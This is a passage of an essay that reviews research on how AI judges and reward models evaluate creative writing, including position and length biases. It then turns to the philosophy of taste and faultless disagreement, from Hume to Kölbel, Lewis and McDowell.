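Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in sentiment. They treated a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum of its features, much as Cao and colleagues did for AI judges. In practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict each reader's choices and recorded how much it relied on each feature. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave more importance to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to themes,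 rhetorical variety and sentiment.

Like verdicts, these importance scores combine perception and preference. The clusters may also partly reflect differences between the stories, because each study had different readers and texts. The business students compared film synopses by a small language model with those by average writers, while one group of experts compared stories by early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. If a feature hardly varied within a set of stories, it couldn't help predict anyone's choices between them. Giving all 101 readers the same stories would remove this problem.

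### When a score below 50% is informative

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts. They first removed texts with serious errors, so that the remaining differences would mostly concern creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified only if at least two of the three favoured the same text. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the pairs that readers disagree about most.

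Fourteen language-model judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from guessing. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%. Scores varied widely between models. On the English pairs, the judge Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7%, far more than guessing could explain with 1,200 pairs. The best reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, reached 81.8%, but two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%.

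Some of the higher scores may come from a preference for longer texts. According to the benchmark's description, the paired texts are similar in length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

Guessing would give a score of about 50%. A score reliably below that is evidence that the judge detects some relevant difference between the texts but tends to prefer the one the annotators rejected, as with the reward model trained on flipped labels. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the judge may detect no difference, or it may detect every difference and share the annotators' taste in only half of the pairs.

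The argument works only with enough pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 72.0% on English poetry and 21.7% on English scripts, which implies 18 right out of 25 poems and 5 out of 23 scripts. These samples are too small to show good taste in poetry and reversed taste in scripts. A judge that guessed would get 5 or fewer of 23 right only about 0.5% of the time, but 14 judges, eight genres and two languages give 224 results, so we should expect about one this low by chance.

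Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the judges all read the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could have lowered every score.

The Chinese results provide better evidence. o3 matched the annotators on 42.0% of the 600 pairs, whereas guessing would usually give between 46% and 54%. On promotional writing (118 pairs, inferred from the percentages), all 14 judges scored below 50%, and o3 scored 28.0%. These judges seem to have responded to something that the annotators disliked or valued less.

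Even so, a judge would score 42% if it chose the rejected text in 16% of pairs and guessed in the other 84%, getting half of those right, so the score doesn't require a thoroughly reversed taste. The difference it detects could also be superficial, such as the use of headings. Position bias alone could produce a low score unless the order of the texts is balanced. The judges date from 2025, so current models may score quite differently.

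### "Creative" and "better"

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found a clearer case of reversed preference. The study followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. A model first learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

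To check that each model could judge at all, they paired 60 short stories with copies whose words they had put in random order. They showed every pair in both orders and asked which story was "more creative" or "better". The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the intact story:

| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 95% | 100% |
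| OLMo-2, after post-training | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after post-training | 40% | 98% |

The fine-tuned Zephyr judge chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time, far too often for guessing, so it must have been able to distinguish the two texts. Its answers to the other question confirm this. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. If so, the judge perceived the difference but applied the wrong standard. Rewording the question largely fixed the problem.

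The final OLMo-2 judge scored 48% for another reason. It mostly chose the same slot, whichever story was in it. When asked which story was better, it could tell a story from scrambled words almost perfectly, so its low score on "more creative" wasn't evidence that it couldn't tell them apart. Other failures did look perceptual. When one of the stories answered a different prompt, judges asked for the better story chose the one that fitted the prompt just 50–70% of the time.

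### Do trained judges prefer predictable stories?

The study mainly aimed to find out whether post-training makes judges favour predictable writing. Post-training clearly makes models write more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured a story's surprise as the average of −log(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability that another model gave each token before seeing it. Post-training reduced surprise by about 24% in Zephyr's stories and about 8% in OLMo-2's.

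They then had each judge compare 200 pairs of intact stories by the other family and fitted the formula

P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable story. If post-training taught judges to like predictable writing, b should become more negative. When judges were asked which story was better, b hardly changed. No judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

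The direction of any preference remains uncertain because the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training. A judge that seemed to like surprising stories might have been responding to some other difference between the stages. The researchers tried to make better pairs from a single model, but the less predictable stories were sometimes incoherent. In one, a map showed a river that the next line said hadn't existed for centuries. A judge that rejected this story might be penalising the contradiction rather than the surprising prose.

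### Judging AI-written stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human raters with an open-source AI judge on 100 human-written stories and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told the raters or the judge who had written the stories. The human raters gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on two of 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration. The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards AI writing.

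The AI judge's bias toward AI stories looks less uniform in the average scores. Human raters also scored the AI stories higher on ten dimensions, though most of the differences could be due to chance. On creativity, the human raters gave AI stories an average of 3.27 and human stories 3.16, a gap of 0.11. The judge gave them 5.00 and 4.90, a gap of 0.10, which was statistically significant because its scores barely varied. The case for bias is stronger on novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the human raters' was 0.15.

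The judge also gave every AI story the maximum score for creativity, so we can't tell from its scores whether it noticed any differences among them. It may just be extremely lenient, which wouldn't affect a pairwise comparison. But leniency doesn't explain why its ranking of the human stories, where its scores varied more, agreed so poorly with people's. The rank correlation for those stories was 0.31 on elaboration, 0.23 on creativity and 0.01 on surprise.

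Differences in what people and the judge count as creative may explain part of this. In the human ratings, creativity was closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. This pattern could mean that the judge applied a different standard, or that it couldn't recognise a surprising turn in a plot. The study also used only one judge, and the human and AI stories were written from different prompts.

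### Praise for vocabulary

A judge's stated standard may not match the one it applies. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, asked DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts, from literary classics to forum posts, and examined the reasoning it wrote first. The model often praised precise vocabulary and word choice. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages to weaken one quality at a time and had the model rate them again. These are the average losses on a ten-point scale over five runs:

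| Change to the passage | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 |
| Flatter rhythm | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

Simplifying the vocabulary had the smallest effect, despite the praise. Scores from a second model, QwQ, showed a similar pattern, falling by 0.40 for vocabulary and 3.20 for structure. The effects also varied between authors. A generic voice lowered the score of Virginia Woolf's passage by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4.

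We can't conclude that the model gives vocabulary little weight, because the edits may have differed in size. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" changes a sentence less than breaking it into fragments does. The model also recognised several of the original classics by author or title, so it may have kept scoring a famous passage highly after a few words had changed. Human ratings of the same edited passages would show whether 0.41 points is too small a penalty. Moëll had no such ratings, so the experiment shows that the model's explanations and scores don't match, but not which is closer to good literary judgement.

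### Agreement between models about K-pop

Without a human standard, researchers can still test whether different models agree. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models rank the songs and music videos of 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared the songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared the videos without sound. Each model compared every pair of items by the same group five times in each order.

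They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, because unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m for m models, or 0.17 for the six audio models and 0.04 for the 28 vision models. The average correlation between pairs of models allows for this:

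average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

By this formula, the average correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos. The models agreed much more about videos, and for some groups they hardly agreed about songs.

The models' low agreement about songs could mean that they have different tastes or that they can't hear the relevant differences. Wang and colleagues combined each model's repeated comparisons into one ranking, but how consistently each model chose could help to distinguish these explanations, as it could for the general readers. High agreement is also ambiguous, because models with similar training could share a superficial preference, such as for bright colours or fast editing.

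### Marking a judge when several answers are defensible

Most tests of AI judges assume that each comparison has one right answer. That is reasonable for scrambled text, but two good stories may differ mainly in style, and a careful reader could defend either choice. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) called this rating indeterminacy. Forced-choice tests hide it because raters must pick one answer even when they would accept both.

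Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of stories. In 40 pairs, one story is clearly better. In the other 60, one story is plain and the other ornate, and raters consider either choice reasonable, though most pick the plain story when forced to choose. Judge 1 chooses correctly in all 40 clear pairs and picks the ornate story in the other 60. Judge 2 guesses in the clear pairs, getting 20 right, and always picks the plain story in the rest.

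| | Clear pairs matched | Open pairs matched | Forced-choice score | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% | 100% |
| Judge 2 | 20 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 80% | 80% |

Judge 2 gets a much higher forced-choice score than Judge 1, even though Judge 2 makes 20 indefensible choices and Judge 1 makes none. Judge 1 scores 40%, which is below chance. This indicates that Judge 1 can detect a difference between the stories, but it also makes Judge 1's preference look like an error.

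Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable and checking whether the judge's answer is among them. In the creative-writing studies, this would mean letting readers say that both passages are good. That would help distinguish real disagreement between experts and general readers from cases where each group has only a slight preference. It would not settle whether either group is mistaken when they do disagree.

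Even a coin toss would pass all 60 open pairs under this marking scheme, so researchers need enough clear pairs to test perception. They also need to examine the judge's choices on the open pairs separately, especially if they plan to use the judge for training. Judge 1's choices are all defensible, but a model trained on them would learn to write ornate stories every time.

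## Can two competent judges disagree about value without either being wrong?

Two careful readers sometimes prefer different stories even though neither has missed anything in the text. Philosophers have long argued about whether one of them must be wrong, and much of the argument goes back to Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict: that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who experiences it, so no one's taste is better than anyone else's, and that some opinions about taste are absurd. He thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

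### Iron and leather

Hume takes his main example from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume calls the kinsmen's ability delicacy of taste, meaning senses so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they pick out every ingredient. By that definition each kinsman apparently fell short, since each missed a taste that the other correctly detected.

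The key proves that the kinsmen detected something real, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that nothing in the story links the taste of leather to a judgement of the wine's quality. Another taster could have noticed the leather and liked it.

Delicacy is one of five traits that Hume expects of a "true judge". He describes what goes wrong when a critic lacks each one. The last column is a rough classification in terms of perception and preference, not Hume's own:

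| Trait | What happens without it | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the more obvious qualities | Perception |
| Practice | The verdict is confused and hesitant | Perception |
| Good sense | The critic misses the beauties of design and reasoning | Perception |
| Comparison | The critic admires trivial beauties | Preference (strictness) |
| Freedom from prejudice | The critic's natural feelings are distorted | Preference (bias) |

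Someone who has seen only crude paintings may praise one that an experienced viewer would reject, even if both notice the same things in it. So comparison with other works mainly affects how strict a judge is. Freedom from prejudice requires critics to set aside any friendship or hostility towards the author and to judge a work from the standpoint of its intended audience. An AI judge that favoured its own writing because it recognised the author would fail this requirement, however skilled a reader it was.

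The classification is rough because good sense also keeps prejudice in check, and practice also teaches critics how much praise each quality deserves. Windsor argues that even delicacy isn't purely perceptual. For Hume, beauty depends on feeling, so a delicate critic must both notice a quality and respond to it with approval or dislike.

### Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, but he expects some disagreement to survive even among people with sound taste. One cause is temperament, which can change with age. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Readers also differ in whether they prefer a concise style or a rich one, and in how many faults they will forgive for a single fine passage. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thinks that no standard can decide between them. The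 other cause is the customs of a reader's time and country. For example, English and French audiences in Hume's day didn't enjoy a comedy by Terence in which the central woman never appears on stage.

The reader who can't forgive a blemish and the reader who pardons twenty may both have found every fault and differ only in preference. But Hume wouldn't excuse every preference, because he also requires critics to judge a work by its purpose. He says the purpose of history is to instruct, and a summary of a council's report presumably exists to inform. On this view, two judges could blamelessly disagree about whether a short accurate summary is better than a long accurate one. The judge that put richness first in the library example would still be at fault for accepting a summary that misstated the saving.

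Hume also sets a moral limit. He thinks readers should make allowances for unfamiliar customs, such as princesses fetching water from a spring, but he counts it as a real defect if a poem describes vicious conduct without condemning it. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that critics adopt the standpoint of the intended audience, since that audience may have shared the poet's morals.

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) gives blameless disagreement a larger role. It argues that the joint verdict of good judges is the standard because it encompasses their blameless differences, rather than because they converge on it. Such a standard would resemble the sets of acceptable answers that Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting from raters. It could rule out ranking Ogilby as Milton's equal but couldn't determine whether Ovid or Horace is better,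 so it would settle fewer disputes than a single verdict would.

### Finding good critics without assuming the answer

In 1967 Peter Kivy described an apparent circle in Hume's account. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are those who approve good works. Researchers would face a similar circle if they chose expert raters for agreeing with accepted verdicts and then used those raters to decide which verdicts to accept.

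One defence is that the circle affects only our ability to identify good critics, not whether they exist. Windsor finds this inadequate, because it would leave us with no reason to believe a standard exists. He replies that Hume has an independent way to identify good art, which scholars call the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. We can observe this without first deciding who the good critics are. People can then derive general rules about what pleases from such works, and use those rules to test critics.

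Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery who disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large, and the other admits missing it. If this happens repeatedly, the second visitor has good reason to credit the first with more delicate taste. The rule about proportion gives only a provisional reason to call the hand's size a fault, since it wouldn't apply to a cubist painting.

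The reply depends on how reliable the test of time is. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained his reputation only in the early twentieth, and Hume doesn't specify how many ages or nations a work must please. Hume appeals to universal agreement to explain what makes the five traits good ones for a critic to have, but Windsor notes that the renowned critic Clement Greenberg avoided studying a painting at length before reaching a verdict.

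Windsor therefore suggests allowing for several aesthetic "worlds", each with its own shared responses and good critics. This makes Hume's account more plausible, but it then can't settle disputes between worlds. Literary experts and general readers who disagree about AI writing might belong to different worlds. A chatbot's answers are also too new to have passed Hume's test of time, so researchers who need a standard for them must rely on present-day readers.

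### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

In a 2002 paper on Hume's essay, Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what the best critics enjoy, even if we could identify them. A reader who loves thrillers might accept that ideal critics prefer Proust and still see no reason to change books. Levinson answers that critics who can fully appreciate masterpieces, the works that have passed the test of time, have shown that they can find unusually rewarding experiences in art. Their preferences are therefore evidence of where other people could find such experiences too, which gives the thriller reader a self-interested reason to try Proust.

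The strength of that reason depends on how closely the reader resembles the critic. If they differ in temperament, the reader may never get as much from Proust as the critic does. Similarly, an AI judge's recommendation would give someone a reason to read a story only if it predicted what that person could come to enjoy, however much the judge could detect in the text.

Levinson also worried that perfecting our taste would make us all alike. If ideal critics prefer the same works, none of them has a distinctive "aesthetic personality". Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, examines three replies that Levinson gave in a later paper. These are that ideal critics would have reached their shared taste by different paths, could prefer different works among those they considered equally good, and would experience the same works differently.

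Levinson puts most weight on the freedom to choose between equally good works, which is close to Hume's innocent preferences. Riggle objects that such a choice may reveal little about a critic's personality. Two critics may agree about the value of Warhol and Motherwell, even if one happens to want to see a Warhol today and the other a Motherwell. He is also not convinced that the critics' experiences would differ much, since critics who agree about a huge range of works probably do so for similar reasons.

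*On the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle 2015) objects to perfecting one's taste to match an ideal critic's, mainly because this could threaten personal attachments. Riggle doubts that uniqueness is what matters, since he wouldn't mind if someone in every city shared his taste. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, the painter Morandi and the band Radiohead. An ideal critic promises Oliver access to all the aesthetic value in the world if he perfects his taste, but Oliver hesitates because he might lose attachments that partly make him who he is. An ideal critic couldn't love everything worth loving either, and strong attachments may make it difficult even to imagine loving something very different.

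Riggle concedes that ideal critics may still be a good standard for settling disputes about artistic merit, but he objects to treating them as a guide to how everyone should live. This distinction would matter little for an AI judge ranking competition entries, but a great deal for one choosing books for Oliver.

Other Humeans ask what we would enjoy if our own taste were ideal. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that we are unlikely to know. Refining our taste would also change our aesthetic character, and our responses to art depend on our character and life story. Giving our ideal counterparts superhuman abilities would solve only part of the problem and would undermine a central reason for adopting the theory. Kieran concludes that we have reason to reject accounts of artistic value based on people's responses if those accounts need ideal critics.

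### Finer taste and less broccoli

Finer perception can also change what people like. *Crowdsourcing taste research* defines a supertaster as a person who reports intense bitterness from two chemicals, PROP and PTC, though many people use the word for anyone with a sensitive palate. The paper attributes most of the variation in how bitter PROP tastes to three small differences in one gene. In *Electrophysiological Responses from the Human Tongue to the Six Taste Qualities*, supertasters rated most tastes as more intense than other people did, though not salt. They also had more densely packed fungiform papillae, the small bumps on the tongue that carry taste buds.

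This greater sensitivity seems to include some ability to tell foods apart. According to *Genetic Sensitivity to the Bitter Taste of 6-n-Propylthiouracil (PROP)*, most studies found that people who couldn't taste PROP were worse at distinguishing how fatty or creamy certain foods were. People who find PROP extremely bitter are typically less willing to eat vegetables of the cabbage family. The review *Impact of Taste on Food Choices in Adolescence* reports a correlation of −0.155 between perceived bitterness and a preference for dark chocolate, and −0.144 for chilli peppers. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived bitterness accounts for only about 2% of the variation in each preference.

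Suppose two diners both start at 8 out of 10 for a plate of broccoli and take off half a point for each unit of bitterness they taste. One tastes 2 units and gives the broccoli 7, while the other tastes 10 units and gives it 3. Their priorities are identical, and the second diner likes the broccoli less only because it tastes more bitter to them. Asking both how bitter it tasted would reveal the difference, provided they used the bitterness scale in the same way.

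Neither diner needs to be wrong. A discrimination test could show that the supertaster detects a compound that the other misses, much as the key proved Sancho's kinsmen right. But no test could establish how bitter broccoli ought to taste. Hume traces blameless disagreement mainly to temperament and custom, whereas this one begins in the senses. *The Interpersonal Variability of Gustatory Sensation* suggests that people's sensations may vary in many other ways too, which would explain some disagreements about food without reference to social hierarchy.

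### Three claims that can't all be true

Imagine that two judges compare a long summary and a short one, both accurate, and correctly identify the same attributes in each. One judge says that the long summary is better, and the other denies it. It is tempting to accept all of these claims:

1. The judges disagree, because one accepts a claim that the other rejects.
2. Neither judge is mistaken.
3. A claim and its denial can't both be true, and anyone who accepts an untrue claim is mistaken.

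In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel defends the possibility of two judges disagreeing without either being mistaken. He also sets out a proof that this is impossible. Roughly, if one judge accepts a claim that the other rejects, and only one of them can be right, the other must be mistaken. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by changing the rule about what counts as a mistake.

Realists accept that one judge is mistaken, even if both were careful and neither deserves blame, because one summary really is better. *Hume's Standard of Taste*, a chapter of a book on aesthetic realism, gives a similar reading of Hume, in which true judges discover the standard instead of creating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* disagrees, arguing that Hume isn't a realist about value, since he thinks verdicts of taste are feelings and can't be true or false, but he isn't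 a relativist either, since he thinks some tastes are better than others.

The main difficulty for realists is explaining what the mistaken judge got wrong if it found every attribute and knew what the summary was for. They could answer that it failed to recognise how much the attributes matter. Bad priorities would then be a failure of perception, and the distinction between perception and preference would largely disappear. Tests with checkable answers couldn't detect this failure, because they measure only whether a judge has found an attribute.

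Contextualists hold that every verdict refers implicitly to a standard, so the two judges are making different claims. One means that the long summary is better for readers who want detail, and the other means that it isn't better for readers in a hurry, so both can be right. This fits AI judges that receive written criteria, since the criteria state much of the standard explicitly. On this view, perception is the ability to apply a standard accurately, and preference determines which standard a judge applies.

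Contextualism seems to leave the two judges with nothing to disagree about. If someone in Paris says "It's raining here", it would be odd for someone in London to reply "No, it isn't", yet people contradict each other's verdicts of taste all the time. Contextualists may reply that such people are arguing about which standard to use. That works well for a committee that must publish one summary, but it is less convincing for two diners who contradict each other about broccoli and have nothing to decide together.

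Relativists hold that both judges are assessing the same claim, but that its truth depends on perspective. Kölbel's revised rule is that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. If the long summary is better from one judge's perspective but not from the other's, the first can believe it is better and the second can deny it without either breaking the rule. A judge's perspective includes its preferences, but a judge that perceives the summary poorly can still reach a verdict that is false from its own perspective.

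It is less clear why this still counts as disagreement. Some philosophers think that "Socrates is sitting" expresses a single claim that is true at some times and false at others. Even if they are right, a person who accepts it at noon doesn't disagree with one who rejects it at midnight. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) tries to restore the disagreement by making a claim's truth depend on the perspective of whoever assesses it, who need not be the person who made it. Each judge must then regard the other's verdict as untrue.

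MacFarlane's view makes the disagreement more genuine but less faultless. Both judges may have followed the rules for giving verdicts, but nobody can consistently call both verdicts true. The view also implies that people should take back old verdicts when their tastes change. Chase, Dennett's coffee taster, would have to withdraw his earlier praise even if the coffee tasted exactly as it had six years before.

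Expressivists think that someone who calls the long summary better is expressing a preference for it, not making an ordinary claim. Two people can have conflicting preferences without either having a false belief. Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude, and gave the example of two people who plan to dine together when only one wants a restaurant with music. The split between perception and preference is sharpest on this view, because perception supplies beliefs about an output's attributes and the verdict adds only an attitude.

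Expressivism's best-known difficulty, which Peter Geach developed from Gottlob Frege's work, concerns logic. Someone can say "If the long summary is better, the council should publish it" without expressing any preference for the long summary. If they add "The long summary is better", it follows that the council should publish it. The inference is valid only if "better" means the same in both sentences, so its meaning can't simply be the expression of a preference. Expressivists have offered several solutions, but none is generally accepted.

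Hume's view of verdicts as feelings brings him close to expressivism. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a verdict that only reported or expressed the speaker's pleasure wouldn't recommend the work to anyone else. Hume needs verdicts to do more than that, so he expects critics to adopt a point of view that others can share. Applying expressivism to AI judges raises a further problem, because it is unclear whether a language model has attitudes to express.

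### Lewis on ideal conditions

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) explains value without relying on a group of exceptional critics. Lewis argues that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. For him, valuing something means wanting to want it. A thoughtful addict may want a drug without wanting to want it, and so doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether a quiet life is valuable, we would have to imagine as fully as possible what living it would be like.

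Lewis's "we" refers to a group that includes the speaker, and different groups might have different dispositions. If people responded differently even under ideal conditions, the same thing could be a value for one group and not for another. Lewis doesn't assume that people are all alike, so his theory allows for blameless disagreement without implying that it occurs.

Researchers could use the theory to look for blameless disagreement between judges. Imaginative acquaintance plays a role similar to perception, and the disposition that remains resembles a preference. Researchers could give two judges all the relevant information, check that both had identified every attribute, and see whether their verdicts still differed. Any remaining difference would probably be one of preference, though preferences can also be defective, for example when they come from prejudice.

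Supertasters complicate this test, because two diners may be unable to experience the same taste however much broccoli they eat. Kieran's objection that ideal conditions are far from any we can create also applies, so an experiment can show at most that a disagreement has persisted through every improvement tried so far.

### Can an outsider recognise courage?

Checking that both judges have identified every attribute may be difficult, because attributes such as tact and insight are partly evaluative, and a judge might need some grasp of the values behind them to recognise them. John McDowell makes an argument of this kind in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), against the view that an evaluative concept such as courage combines a neutral description, which anyone could learn to apply, with a separate attitude of approval.

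If that view were correct, an outsider could learn which acts a community would call courageous without understanding why its members admire courage. McDowell doubts that this is always possible. Running into a burning house to save a child is courageous, while running in to save a hat is reckless. Admitting a serious mistake to an employer may also be courageous, though it looks nothing like running into a fire. Courageous acts may have nothing in common that an outsider could identify without seeing why people admire them. McDowell thinks the outsider may at least have to try to make sense of this admiration from the inside, though he doesn't insist that they come to share the community's values.

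If he is right, perception and preference aren't independent for such concepts. A judge that didn't understand why people value tact couldn't reliably identify tactful replies. Its failure on a test of tact would look like poor perception, even if it could accurately report every word and grammatical feature of the text. To improve, it would need a better understanding of the people who care about tact, rather than more information about the text.

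Critics reply that an outsider can learn how a community uses a word without sharing its outlook. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn evaluative words from a limited set of examples and then apply them to new cases in broadly similar ways. They concluded that the examples must share some pattern, however complicated, which an outsider could in principle learn too. McDowell's defenders can answer that people may be able to follow the pattern only because they respond to it in similar ways, as someone might learn what a group finds funny by coming to share its sense of humour.

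A reward model trained on human labels is a practical test of whether such an outsider can succeed. Agreement with the labels on familiar cases is weak evidence of success, since Sibley's man without taste could also agree by following rules about superficial features. Failure on unfamiliar cases, as with Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, isn't decisive either, because the labels there may reflect different standards, so a person who had learned from the same examples might have failed too.

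A better test would separate an evaluative attribute, such as tact, from its usual signs. Researchers could write tactful replies without apologies or hedges and tactless replies full of them, then ask judges which replies were tactful. A judge that classified them as people do would have learned to track the concept, whether or not it shared the outlook behind it. If it then preferred the tactless replies, this would show a difference in preference, because it had already shown it could recognise tact.
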